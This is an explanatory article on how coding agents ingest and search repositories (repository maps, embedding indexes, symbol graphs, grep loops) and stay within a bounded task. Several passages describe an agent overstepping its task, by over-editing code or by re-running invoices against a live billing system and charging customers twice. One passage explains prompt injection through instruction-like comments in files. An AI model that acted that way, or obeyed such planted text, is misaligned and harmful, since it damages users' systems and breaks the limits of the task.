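# How autonomous coding agents gather context from a repository and keep to a bounded task

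## What a coding agent does with a repository and a task

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. A person gives it a task in ordinary words and access to a codebase, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it judges the work finished. Examples include Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Older coding assistants worked from the file on the programmer's screen and suggested the next few lines, while a coding agent can access the whole project and usually the machine it is stored on.

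A repository is the directory of files that holds a project's code, together with a record of the project's history, usually kept by the program Git. Each entry in that history is a commit, a saved state of the files with a note of who changed what. A patch, or diff, is the set of line changes between two states. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) defines an agent's patch as the difference between the repository before the agent's first action and after its last. Most repositories also hold a test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the results.

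Suppose an online shop keeps its software in a repository of 400,000 lines. A developer gives a coding agent a ticket that reads "Invoices dated 29 February fail to import", without further comment. The fault is in one file, `billing/dates.py`, which turns the text of a date into a value the program can use. Three other modules (separate parts of the program) call that file. The agent starts with only the text of the ticket and the repository's directory, without any information about where the fault is or which modules call the file.

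### The agent loop

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, reduce the anatomy of an agent to a sum: model plus harness. The harness is the ordinary program around the model, which supplies the tools, assembles the text the model sees, applies permissions and runs the loop. They compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found variants of the same loop in every one. The smallest, a research baseline called mini-SWE-agent, needs roughly 100 lines for its working core, while Codex runs to about 1.1 million. Most of the extra bulk in the commercial systems goes on safety, user interface and extensions. (Benchmark designers also use "harness" for the program that runs a whole agent against a set of test tasks, which is a different thing.)

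The model by itself only turns text into more text. It reads and writes in tokens, which often cover a few characters of code. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each reply from the model is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory.

On the first pass for the invoice ticket, the harness might send the model its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the ticket. The model replies with a request to search the repository for the word "invoice", but the search has not run yet. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes three layers, in which the model chooses a step, the harness checks it against policy and routes it, and the operating system carries it out. The search produces a list of files and matching lines, which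 the harness appends to the conversation so far before querying the model again. On later passes the model requests tool calls to open a file, then to change some lines in it, then to run the tests. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and the developer gets a message that leap-day invoices now import.

Anthropic's documentation calls each pass a turn and estimates that a quick question about which files are present takes two or three turns. A request to restructure a module and update its tests can involve a chain of dozens of tool calls. OpenAI uses "turn" for the whole exchange from the user's message to the final reply, so a "ten-turn session" can mean very different amounts of work in the two companies' documents.

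Two details of the loop matter for keeping an agent to its task. First, if the permission rules forbid a tool call, the harness returns a rejection message instead of a result, and the agent can continue. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Second, an agent can do a lot between one human message and the next. In UT Austin's worked example, a developer types a two-sentence request to fix the handling of empty queries and run the relevant checks. The agent then starts six reasonable processes that the developer did not type: a text search, two test runs, a diff, a style checker and a type checker.

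Everything the model reads accumulates in its context window, the text that it can take into account at one step. The window has a fixed size in tokens, and Bolin points out that the model's own output counts against it too. Because the harness resends the whole history on every pass, the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of passes. If each pass adds 3,000 tokens, the fortieth prompt holds 120,000 tokens, and the forty prompts together hold nearly 2.5 million. Providers reduce the computation by caching. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation for that part, but the cached text still takes up space in the window. When a session nears the limit, the harness compacts it, replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may not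 survive this. For example, the summary could drop a developer's opening instruction to "leave the tax module alone".

### Finding the code, and knowing where to stop

The agent's first problem is the size of its window. At roughly ten tokens a line, the shop's 400,000 lines come to four million tokens. By comparison, when the research organisation Epoch AI tests agents on real bug reports, it allows 2 million uncached tokens for an entire attempt (*SWE-bench Verified*). It has seen models hit its limits only in odd cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for repositories in general, including everything exceeds what models can take, while the file with the bug is too little. So the agent has to find the small part that matters. Developers can pack, map or index the repository in advance to help, or leave the agent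 to search as it goes.

The relevant code includes more than the faulty lines. An agent can find and repair the fault in `billing/dates.py`, but if it never learns that the date function has three other callers, its repair may change what the function returns and break all three.

The agent must also work out where the task ends. The task scope is the set of changes and actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. The ticket clearly covers repairing the date function, and a new test for leap days is probably welcome. It is hard to read the ticket's seven words as a request to modernise date handling across the billing code, even if that code is untidy. Somebody will also need to re-import the invoices that have already failed, but it is unclear from the ticket whether the agent should do this.

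Real tickets often give this little detail. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from GitHub issues, which are bug reports or change requests filed by users of the code-hosting site. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks and flagged 38.3% because the description was too vague. That share is on the high side, since a complaint from any one of a task's three reviewers was enough to flag it. In one issue from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user noticed that the program ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether he was missing something. An agent cannot tell from that text whether the behaviour is a bug or intentional. The project's developers decided to add a warning that the setting was being phased out, and they agreed on its exact wording in a discussion that the issue does not contain.

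A developer with a ticket like that would ask a colleague. An agent can ask too, since Bolin notes that the loop's final message may be a question to the user. But an agent that runs unattended usually has nobody to answer it, so when it stops depends on the model's own judgement. According to Anthropic's documentation, a loop without limits suits well-scoped tasks but can run long on a prompt like "improve this codebase". The documentation gives no measurements to support this, so it is only a vendor's practical advice.

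Gathering context and keeping to the task also interfere with each other. To find the three callers, the agent has to read surrounding code, and it comes across untidy code that has nothing to do with leap days. Luo and colleagues compared 28 repair systems and associated larger patches with broad context, among other design choices. Because the study compared existing systems, it cannot show that the reading caused the extra edits, but it is a reason to treat search and scope as connected.

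### Two kinds of excess

An agent that corrects the leap-year check in `billing/dates.py` might also rename several variables, rewrite a neighbouring function and add an unneeded helper. Researchers call this over-editing. Goel and colleagues test for it by reverting each separate edit in a patch and rerunning the task's tests. If the tests still pass, they count that edit as unneeded. They treat the share of unneeded edits as an upper limit because tests miss some behaviour the developer wanted.

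Suppose instead that the agent changes three lines, all of them necessary. To test the repair, it runs the failed invoices through the shop's live system, which bills customers a second time. The patch is correct, but the agent has caused harm through an overeager action, one outside the task's scope that an agent takes while carrying out a harmless request.

These two failures leave evidence in different places. Unneeded edits that survive to the end of the session appear in the diff, where a reviewer can see and remove them. A command that changed a database appears only in the record of tool calls, which may not have been kept or read. File edits are also easier to undo. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and the user can restore that version. Anthropic's documentation says that actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems cannot be checkpointed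 this way, yet it also says the agent can run any terminal command the user could. The two failures can overlap, as when an agent edits a file that the developer had put off limits, but a method that catches one will often miss the other.

### Two benchmarks, and what a passing test leaves open

Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from two sets of tasks. One is SWE-bench Verified, the 500 SWE-bench tasks that passed review by OpenAI's 93 developers. They come from 12 open-source Python repositories, and most are small. The reviewers judged that 196 would take a developer under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the tests that will grade its work. The first set of tests fails before the fix and should pass after it. The second set passes before the fix and should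 still pass afterwards, which guards against damage elsewhere. For the shop's ticket, the first set would include importing an invoice dated 29 February, and the second would cover ordinary dates and might also cover the three other modules.

The benchmark is no longer a reliable measure of ability, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That rate does not carry over to all 500 tasks, because the audit covered only ones that were hard for o3, but those 82 alone make up about one in six of the whole set. One of them, from the mathematics library SymPy, penalizes models for staying within scope.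 Its tests come from a change that fixed three problems, but its description mentions only one. Models often made the fix described and still failed the tests.

The same audit found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A model that has memorized the developer's fix can use it to choose which file to open and to keep the repair short, so results on this benchmark may overstate how well agents find relevant code and avoid unnecessary edits.

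DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, avoids some of this. (An unrelated agent method has the same name.) It consists of 113 longer tasks across 91 repositories. The tasks were written from scratch and the solutions were never contributed back to the projects, which Epoch AI notes should limit the chance that a model saw them in training. The grading programs, also hand-written, check what the software does rather than how it is implemented. *MemTrace* (2026) counts 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and five each in JavaScript and Rust, so there is little evidence for conclusions about the last two languages. Most of the work is adding features. In the patches that Goel and colleagues collected, a DeepSWE solution contains about 28 separate edits on average, compared with four or five for SWE-bench Verified.

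Neither benchmark measures restraint. A pass shows that the requested behaviour is present and that the tested behaviour still works. Goel and colleagues give the example of an agent that could fix a three-line bug by rewriting fifty lines and still pass. They cite a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmarks are even less informative about unauthorised actions. DeepSWE agents work in sealed containers without internet access, and Epoch AI also runs SWE-bench Verified without network access, so agents have no live billing system to misuse.

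## Turning a repository into something a model can read or search

The leap-day repair in the invoice shop depends on perhaps a few hundred of the repository's 400,000 lines. Repository ingestion converts the files into a form in which a model can read or find those lines. The result may be one long text, a short outline of the code, a searchable store of fragments, or a graph of which functions use which. All four start with the same preparatory steps, and a mistake in those steps carries through to the result.

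### Choosing the files and cutting them up

An ingestion program begins by listing files. Git can list the files it tracks, which leaves out much of the clutter because developers name temporary files, build output and local settings in a `.gitignore` file. Some vendors add their own ignore file. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also reads `.cursorignore`, and its vendor says that ignoring large generated files makes search more accurate.

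The ignore rules rarely catch everything. Images and compiled files are useless as text, so the program drops them. Generated code is readable, but a repair to it disappears the next time the generator runs. Vendored libraries, which are copies of other people's code kept in the repository, are harder to decide on. If the shop keeps a copy of a date library, indexing it fills every search for "date" with code the shop did not write, but leaving it out hides behaviour that `billing/dates.py` relies on.

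Git stores a symbolic link as a short text containing the path of another file or directory. A program that follows these links can read the same directory twice, enter a loop, or leave the repository and read the developer's private files. A submodule is a pointer to one commit of another repository, and its directory is empty until somebody downloads that repository.

The filters have to work the same way on every later update. *CodeNib* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that builds a text index, an embedding index and a code graph of the same commit, and compares its updated indexes with fresh rebuilds. Four updated indexes retained six extra documents because the program filtered parent directories differently when it processed one file at a time. All 32 sample searches returned the same results as the rebuild, so the error could not have been found from those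 searches alone.

Search indexes usually store pieces of files, called chunks. *Chunking*, a design document from the code-hosting company GitLab, explains that embedding models limit how much text they accept, for example to 2,048 tokens, and that smaller chunks give more precise results. By default, GitLab cuts every 1,000 bytes without regard to the code's structure. At 40 bytes a line, that is about 25 lines, so a cut can easily separate a function's name from a faulty line inside it.

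The alternative is to split code by syntax. Tree-sitter, an open-source parsing library, turns source code into a tree of its grammatical parts, which shows where each function starts and ends. CodeNib uses it to split code in 14 languages, and records the path and line range of each chunk so that every search result can be traced to its source. Splitting by syntax also reduces the work of updating the index. If a file is split every 1,000 bytes, adding a line at the top changes every chunk after it, whereas function-sized chunks change only where the edit falls. GitLab does not let a project change its chunking strategy once it has its embedding model, because GitLab would have to index everything again.

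### Packed text

The simplest approach is to put every remaining file into a single document, each under its path. Programs such as Repomix do this. The model receives the actual code, including comments, without relying on a search step that could miss something.

The shop's 4 million tokens would not fit in the context window of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was about one million tokens in 2025. The window would hold about a quarter of the code, and less once the ticket, the instructions and the model's own output were included. At ten tokens a line, a window that size has room for at most 100,000 lines.

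Packing therefore suits small projects, or one directory of a large one. *Codebase as Chat Context* (partiaga and tgao3701908, 2025) describes a design for GitLab's chat assistant that works this way. If the user points to a directory with only a few files, the assistant includes their full contents, and otherwise it searches. If the shop's `billing` directory has 12,000 lines, it packs into 120,000 tokens. That is manageable once, but resending it over forty passes adds 4.8 million tokens to the total.

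A packed text loses only what the filters removed, but it doesn't show the model which parts matter. It also becomes outdated as soon as the agent edits a file. The context window then holds the old `billing/dates.py` near the top and the agent's changes further down. The harness could correct the old copy, but that would alter the beginning of the prompt and invalidate the cached computation for everything after the change.

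### A repository map

A repository map is a short, ranked outline of a project's files and symbols, which are named things such as functions and classes. Aider, an open-source agent that runs in the terminal, popularised the idea. It uses tree-sitter to record which names each file defines and uses, then builds a graph with a node for each file. Each file that uses a name has an edge to the file that defines it, so the shop's three modules that call code in `billing/dates.py` each have an edge to that file.

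Aider ranks the files with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for web pages. The score of a file $f$ is

$$R(f) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{g \to f} \frac{w(g,f)}{W(g)}\,R(g)$$

where $N$ is the number of files and the sum runs over every file $g$ that uses something $f$ defines. The weight $w(g,f)$ grows with how much $g$ uses $f$, and $W(g)$ is the total weight of all edges leaving $g$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. One can picture a reader who follows a random reference 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random file; a file's score is the share of time the reader spends there.

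Suppose the repository contained only `billing/dates.py` and its three callers. The date file uses none of the others, so the usual convention divides its score evenly among all four files. Solving the equations gives the date file 0.54 and each caller 0.15. Aider also weights the first term of the formula towards files already in the conversation and names the user has mentioned. It then prints the key lines of the highest-ranked definitions, such as `def parse_invoice_date(text):`, until it reaches a token budget, which is about 1,000 by default.

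The map omits function bodies, so it can show where a date function is but not that its leap-year check is wrong. PageRank also favours code that many files use. In the small example, the callers rank lowest and would be cut from the map first, even though the agent has to check them before it changes what the function returns. The edges come from matching names. Yu and colleagues point out that a syntactic parser leaves the linking of symbols across files to heuristics, so if two files each define a `parse` function, the map may connect a caller to the wrong one.

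Keeping a map up to date takes fairly little computation, since the program only has to reparse the changed files and recompute the ranks. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 35 seconds to build Aider's map for a SWE-bench Verified task.

### An embedding index

The ticket mentions "29 February", but the faulty code may contain only `is_leap` and some arithmetic, so a search for the ticket's words would miss it. An embedding model is meant to allow searching by meaning instead. It turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers (768 to 3,584 of them in the models that CodeNib uses), and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. GitLab's *Codebase Semantic Indexing* gives the example of a search for "user authentication" that finds code written in terms of "credential verification".

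The index holds one vector per chunk. At search time the program embeds the query as $q$ and scores each chunk $c$ by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(q,c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. Comparing the query with every chunk is fast, at least for ordinary repositories. In CodeNib's tests, the comparison took under a millisecond on average, while a complete query took about 45 milliseconds.

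Embeddings are weaker on exact names, such as an error code or an unusual function. For those, many systems add BM25, a standard formula for keyword search:

$$\text{BM25}(q,c) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,c)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,c) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|c|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,c)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the chunk, $|c|$ is the chunk's length, and $L$ is the average chunk length. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rarer words more weight, so in the shop's code "leap" counts for much more than "invoice", which appears everywhere. The fraction limits how much repeating a word can raise the score. With the common setting $k_1 = 1.2$ and a chunk of average length, ten occurrences of a word score just under twice as much as one. The constant $b$, often 0.75, controls the penalty on long chunks.

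Cosine and BM25 scores are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. CodeNib's hybrid search instead merges the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a chunk $1/(\kappa + r)$ for position $r$ on a list and sums this over both lists. With $\kappa = 60$, a common choice, a chunk ranked second on both lists scores 0.032, while one ranked first on one list and missing from the other scores 0.016.

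GitLab's *Code Embeddings* describes how such an index is kept up to date as the repository changes. When a developer pushes new commits, an indexing program fetches the changed files, splits them into chunks, stores any chunk not already present and deletes stored chunks that no longer occur in those files. A separate queue then sends the new chunks to an embedding model in batches and adds the resulting vectors to the index. Each chunk is identified by a hash, a short value computed from its project, file path and text. Changing any of these changes the hash, so renaming `billing/dates.py` gives all its chunks new identifiers even though the code is the same.

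Embedding is the slow part, at roughly 250 chunks a minute with the model GitLab had when it wrote the design. If the shop's 400,000 lines average 40 bytes, they make 16,000 chunks of 1,000 bytes, which would take a little over an hour to embed. Yu and colleagues ran five embedding models on a data-centre graphics processor and found that build time rose by 0.2 to 4.3 seconds per thousand lines when they embedded function by function. At those rates, the shop's code would take between about 75 seconds and nearly half an hour.

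Storage also matters when a company hosts many projects. *Semantic Code Search Ad-hoc Indexing* (partiaga, 2026) describes how GitLab avoided storing 39 to 118 terabytes by indexing a project only when somebody first searches it. That first search returns a message to try again in a few minutes, and an agent in the middle of a task may not wait that long.

GitLab's index also does not cover feature branches, the separate lines of work on which developers and agents normally make changes, and its designers left local edits out of scope. If the agent rewrites the date function on its own branch and then runs a semantic search, the search returns the old version, and faster indexing would not change that.

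Cursor built its index to track the user's own copy of the code. Stribling (2026), in *Securely indexing large codebases*, explains that the editor computes a hash of every file, and a hash of every folder from the hashes inside it, forming a Merkle tree. An edit to one file changes only that file's hash and those of the folders above it, so the editor and the server can quickly find what differs by comparing hashes from the top down and skipping every folder that matches. Cursor then split the changed files into chunks by syntax and reused the stored vector of any chunk whose text was the same, so re-indexing a renamed file would take almost no computation.

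Stribling also reports that copies of a codebase within one organisation are on average 92% alike. Cursor therefore started a new team member with a colleague's index, and withheld results from any file that the new member's machine could not prove it had. For the slowest 1% of repositories, this cut the wait before the first search from at least four hours to about 21 seconds.

By August 2026 Cursor was giving up its embedding index. Cursor staff wrote in a company forum thread, *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, that models had become so good at text search that the semantic index no longer helped meaningfully. They gave no figures, whereas in January Stribling had credited semantic search with a 12.5% average gain in answer accuracy. Both claims come from Cursor, and outsiders have little to check either against. One user objected that text search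 needs a word to start from, and that embeddings had helped with questions about a concept when he did not know its name in the code. The staff answered that the agent now tries several candidate words in parallel.

Cursor still prepares the repository, but with an index for text patterns. Marti writes in *Fast regex search* that the index is meant to spare agents 15-second waits in very large repositories. According to the forum replies, it takes up about half as much space as the source, stays on the user's machine, and layers the user's edits over the last indexed commit. Cursor does without embeddings, and none of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined uses them to retrieve code.

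Even an up-to-date embedding index returns only a ranked list of passages similar to the query, which may not include all three callers of the date function. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* argues that embedding search is inaccurate for questions that require several jumps through the code, and that its results can lead an agent to give irrelevant passages too much weight. Cognition sells a competing search model, but the first point follows from how embedding search works, since one function can call another without resembling it.

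Yu and colleagues tested whether giving an agent prepared context helps it repair bugs. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a spending limit of $1 per task. It fixed 66 when it started with only the issue, 56 with Aider's repository map added to the first prompt, 63 with ten chunks chosen by BM25 instead, and 69 with ten chosen by embeddings. It fixed the most, 79, when they supplied the same ten embedding-ranked chunks but deleted them from the history once the agent had opened a source file itself.

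The reason seems to be the budget, since a shorter prompt left money for more passes. The agent submitted a patch on 98 tasks with deletion, compared with 81 from the issue alone, and the same share of submitted patches worked. When the researchers doubled the limit on 108 of the tasks, the gap shrank to 50 compared with 46. The original difference also depends heavily on a few projects and is no longer statistically clear after allowing for that. The budget did not count the time CodeNib needed to prepare its context, about two and a half minutes per task.

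### A symbol graph

A symbol graph is better suited to finding the date function's three callers. Its nodes are files, classes and functions, and its edges show which nodes contain, import or refer to others. A call graph is a narrower version that includes only calls. The most reliable edges come from a language server, the program behind an editor's "go to definition" and "find references" commands. It uses the language's rules to work out which definition each name refers to, so it can usually tell apart two functions called `parse`.

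A "find references" request returns a list of files and line numbers, which uses very little of the context window. Short answers mattered in another of CodeNib's experiments. LocAgent, a research agent for locating faults, normally searches with its own graph and keyword index. When Yu and colleagues substituted CodeNib's, the agent finished 78 of 90 runs instead of 65, mostly because it hit token limits less often. A typical code search returned 3,681 characters with CodeNib and 6,375 with LocAgent's own tools. When LocAgent's results were cut to the shorter length, it finished all 90 runs, but its average score for finding the right files fell from 52% to 45%. That comparison covered only 30 tasks.

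A graph contains only the links that the analysis can resolve. If the shop's import job reads a function's name from a settings file and calls that function at runtime, the graph may have no edge between them. The graph also lacks the explanations in comments and documentation.

An agent can query a running language server or look up answers saved in advance. In CodeNib, the saved version was ready in about 1.2 seconds, compared with 6.3 for a live server, and used roughly a quarter of the memory. It gave the same locations as the live server for 86% of definition requests but only 64% of reference requests. Most of the mismatches for Python references left out some of the locations the live server returned. An agent looking for a function's callers could therefore get two instead of three, with no sign that one was missing.

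Building the graph can be slow. In one set of 25 repository snapshots, Yu and colleagues recorded median build times of 0.8 seconds for the BM25 index, 38 seconds for the graph and 59 seconds for the embeddings. Elsewhere in their study, a graph took about ten minutes per repository, and for one scikit-learn task the indexer was still running at the one-hour limit. Compiled languages can need more preparation, because the analysis may require installing the project's libraries or building the project first.

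To avoid a full rebuild after each commit, CodeNib repairs the graph by querying a language server about only the symbols that an edit affected. Across eight repositories held back for testing, the repair finished without an error on all 24 changes to Go and Python code, but the result matched a fresh rebuild on only 13. In seven of the eleven mismatches, two independent rebuilds agreed with each other, so the repaired graph was very probably wrong. The repaired graph matched on every change in the astronomy library astropy and on none in SymPy.

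A stale or damaged graph is harder to notice than stale packed text, because the agent sees only a list of locations, without code to check it against. Embedding updates were much safer than graph repairs. Reusing the vectors of unchanged chunks matched a full rebuild on 27 of 30 changes, at a median of 40 times the speed. For graphs, Yu and colleagues recommend comparing repairs with rebuilds in each repository before relying on repairs, because their earlier results had suggested that repairs were safe for Go and Python in every repository.

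### What ingestion exposes

A file called `.env` in the shop's repository might hold the password to the live billing database. Developers normally list such a file in `.gitignore`, and an ingestion program that respects the list won't open it. But `.gitignore` has no effect on a file that is already committed, and file-level rules don't catch a password typed directly into source code. Packing the repository into text then puts the password in the model's context window, and an index may keep a copy until its next update, even after the password is deleted from the repository. Scanning files before ingestion for strings that look like keys catches some of these cases.

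Exclusion rules can also apply later than a developer expects. According to *Semantic Code Search* (partiaga, 2026), GitLab's search removes results from sensitive files after the query has run, which keeps them out of the answer but doesn't by itself keep the files out of the index. In the Chinese version of its security page, *安全*, Cursor promises only its best efforts to keep files listed in `.cursorignore` out of requests.

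According to the same page, Cursor built the embedding index by uploading code to its own servers, turning it into vectors there, and storing the vectors with an outside database company alongside encrypted file paths. Cursor said in its 2025 documentation that it did not keep the plain text after the request ended. This reminded Willison (2025), a software developer, of research on how much of a text can be recovered from its embedding. Cursor considers recovering code this way fairly difficult, but accepts that someone who broke into the vector database could learn something about the indexed code.

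GitLab's original design sends chunks of code to Google's Vertex AI service for embedding, and GitLab's *Semantic Search* also provides for a model that the customer hosts. An agent that works without embeddings avoids this transfer, but every passage it reads still goes to whoever runs the language model.

When an agent reads a source file, the file's contents enter the same context window as the developer's ticket. Harnesses label file contents as tool results, but a model can still act on a comment that reads like an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anyone who has written a file in the index could attempt it, including outside developers whose libraries are vendored into the repository, and a similarity search may retrieve a passage that nobody on the team has ever read. Refusing all instructions found in files wouldn't work, because some files, such as AGENTS.md,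 exist to give agents instructions.

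## Searching the code during the task

An agent can also start with nothing prepared and list directories, search for text and open files as it works on the ticket, choosing each step based on the last result. Developers call this agentic search. The eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues compared rely on such tools, along with syntax parsing and guidance files that load automatically.

### The search loop

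Two old techniques do most of the work. A glob pattern matches file names, so `billing/*.py` lists the Python files in the billing directory. The program grep prints every line that matches a text pattern, and according to Marti most harnesses default to ripgrep, a newer program for the same job. The agent can also read a slice of a file, such as lines 1 to 80, without loading the rest. It combines these steps in a loop:

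```
guess = the place the ticket points to
repeat:
    choose a listing, a search or a slice of a file that would test the guess
    run it and add the result to the context window
    revise the guess
until the evidence explains the fault and covers the code that depends on it,
      or the step limit runs out
```

Härtel's *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) points out that a programmer in an unfamiliar project works the same way. A search for one class may turn up a second, more important class that would have been hard to anticipate. Anthropic's essay *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) adds that names, folders and file sizes are evidence too. A file called `test_utils.py` probably has a different purpose in a `tests` folder than in `src/core_logic/`.

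The model judges when the evidence is sufficient, and the harness only sets an outer limit, such as the 50 steps that Härtel allowed.

Here is how the loop might run on the invoice ticket. The token counts are illustrative and assume ten tokens per line of code, or twenty when a search also prints the file path.

| Step | Guess | Query | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The import code mentions invoices | Search for `invoice` | The first 250 of several thousand matching lines, mostly in `billing/` | 5,000 |
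| 2 | The import has its own file | List `billing/` | 60 file names, including `import_job.py` and `dates.py` | 300 |
| 3 | The fault is in the import job | Read `billing/import_job.py`, lines 1–120 | The job passes each date to a function named in a setting, `date_parser` | 1,200 |
| 4 | The setting leads to the fault | Search for `date_parser` | A line in a settings file that names `parse_invoice_date` in `billing/dates.py` | 100 |
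| 5 | That function mishandles leap years | Read `billing/dates.py`, lines 1–80 | The check `is_leap` has `==` where it needs `!=` | 800 |
| 6 | Other code may use the function | Search for `parse_invoice_date`, with two lines either side | The definition, the setting, and calls in `billing/reminders.py`, `reports/monthly.py` and `tax/quarters.py` | 800 |

The agent finds the three other callers only in the sixth step. By then it already knows what is wrong, so the ticket doesn't require this search. The agent sees from the results that all three expect the date as text, such as "2024-02-29". The reminders module adds it to a message, the monthly report takes its first seven characters as the month, and the tax module compares it with "2024-04-01". The agent therefore corrects one operator and leaves the return value unchanged.

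If the agent had stopped after the fifth step, correcting the operator would still have been safe, but only by luck. The agent might instead have replaced the hand-written code with Python's built-in date parser, which handles leap years correctly but returns a date object, not text. The import job only passes the value to the database, which accepts either, so leap-day invoices would import and a test of the ticket would pass. But the other three modules would crash the next time they ran, because Python can't join a date object to text, take its first seven characters or compare it with text.

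Text search also found the setting, which a symbol graph might have missed. Text search would still miss a caller that builds the function's name from pieces at runtime.

The six results total 8,200 tokens, about 0.2% of the repository. But the harness resends earlier results on every pass, so the seven prompts up to the agent's first edit contain a total of 39,000 tokens of search results. The first search accounts for 30,000 of those, although the agent learned little from it beyond a directory name. Listing the files with "import" in their names would have used far fewer tokens.

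Real repairs take longer. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The average number of model calls for a completed task, including edits and tests, ranged from 24.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 to 62.5 with Kimi K2.6. Opus also used the fewest tokens, 367,000, and Kimi the most, about 1.4 million, counting text that the harness resent.

### Why some developers dropped their indexes

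Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a May 2025 podcast interview (Latent Space's *Claude Code*) that very early versions of the tool indexed the codebase with off-the-shelf embeddings, which worked pretty well. The team tried several other search tools and settled on letting the model run ordinary glob and grep searches for as many rounds as it needed. Cherny said this outperformed everything else "by a lot". When the hosts asked which benchmark he meant, he mentioned some internal ones but called the evidence "mostly vibes".

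Cherny also gave reasons that don't depend on a benchmark. An index goes out of date as the code changes, and it has to be stored somewhere, so a company has to worry about its provider being hacked. He said agentic search avoids both problems but is slower and uses more tokens. The Pragmatic Engineer summarises another interview, in which Cherny described trying local vector databases and an index that a model built recursively. He gave stale indexes and complicated permissions as drawbacks.

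Other developers reached the same view. jxnl.co's *Why I stopped using RAG for coding agents and you should too* (2025) reports a conversation with Nik, a developer of the coding agent Cline, who had earlier built a popular open-source project on embedding search. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching passages and adding them to a model's prompt.) Nik argues that code is logical and structured enough for an agent to explore directly.

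Freshness seems the strongest of these reasons. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* gives the example of an index that returns a function the team renamed two weeks ago, with no sign that the result is old. A text search reads the files on disk, including the line the agent changed a minute earlier. Freshness is a weaker argument against an index like Cursor's, which followed the user's edits. Privacy is a weaker reason than freshness, since the agent still sends code to the model's provider.

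Härtel measured the extra cost of searching on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a changed line belonged to a bug fix. Agents that searched for themselves cost 1.2 to 3.2 times as much as the same models reading material a researcher had selected, and neither approach was clearly more accurate. The ratio could differ for repairs, which also involve editing and testing.

Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* reports that 26.1% of the grep searches by Amazon's coding agent Kiro used an incorrect pattern and failed silently. The agent then opened files directly or tried other queries, which took about five extra turns each time. Adding one line to the tool's description reduced the rate to 0.3%.

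Grep also needs a word to search for, as one Cursor user objected. In the worked run, the agent never searched for "February" or "leap", because it could follow the code from the import job to the fault. A question is harder to answer without such a starting point.

This is the main argument for a hybrid, an agent that has both text search and an index. Cursor claims in its June 2026 documentation, in a copy published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), that the benefit is largest for codebases of more than 1,000 files. Jain adds in *Improving agent with semantic search* that users kept more of the agent's code and made fewer dissatisfied requests. Cursor was giving up the index two months after the June documentation. GitHub reports only a modest effect on whole tasks in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026). Its agent took 2% less time with the new search tool, and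 quality did not change.

An index also doesn't help if the agent ignores it. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had both an index and a local copy of the code. In early experiments, the agent skipped the index on some issues, so the testers had to tell it to query the index first.

Anthropic's essay describes Claude Code as a hybrid, but in a weaker sense, since the harness loads the project's guidance file at the start and the agent finds the rest by searching. The essay suggests that prepared retrieval may be better suited to material that changes less, such as legal documents. For code, an index is most useful for finding a first file when the agent has no name to search for. Once the agent starts editing, text search is safer because it can't return an old version of a file.

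### Why the window must stay small

In Härtel's tests, models that received all their material at once sometimes failed because it overflowed the context window. The agents never failed this way because they read selectively.

Accuracy can fall well before the window is full. As the window holds more tokens, the model recalls information from them less accurately, which Anthropic calls context rot. Anthropic attributes this partly to training, which contains more short texts than long ones, and partly to the design of the models. A language model relates every token to the others, so $n$ tokens form about $n^2$ pairs. The 8,200 tokens of search results in the worked run form about 67 million pairs, while a prompt of 120,000 tokens forms 14.4 billion, more than 200 times as many. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy falls. Anthropic's essay gives no figures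 and describes a gradual decline that is worse in some models than in others.

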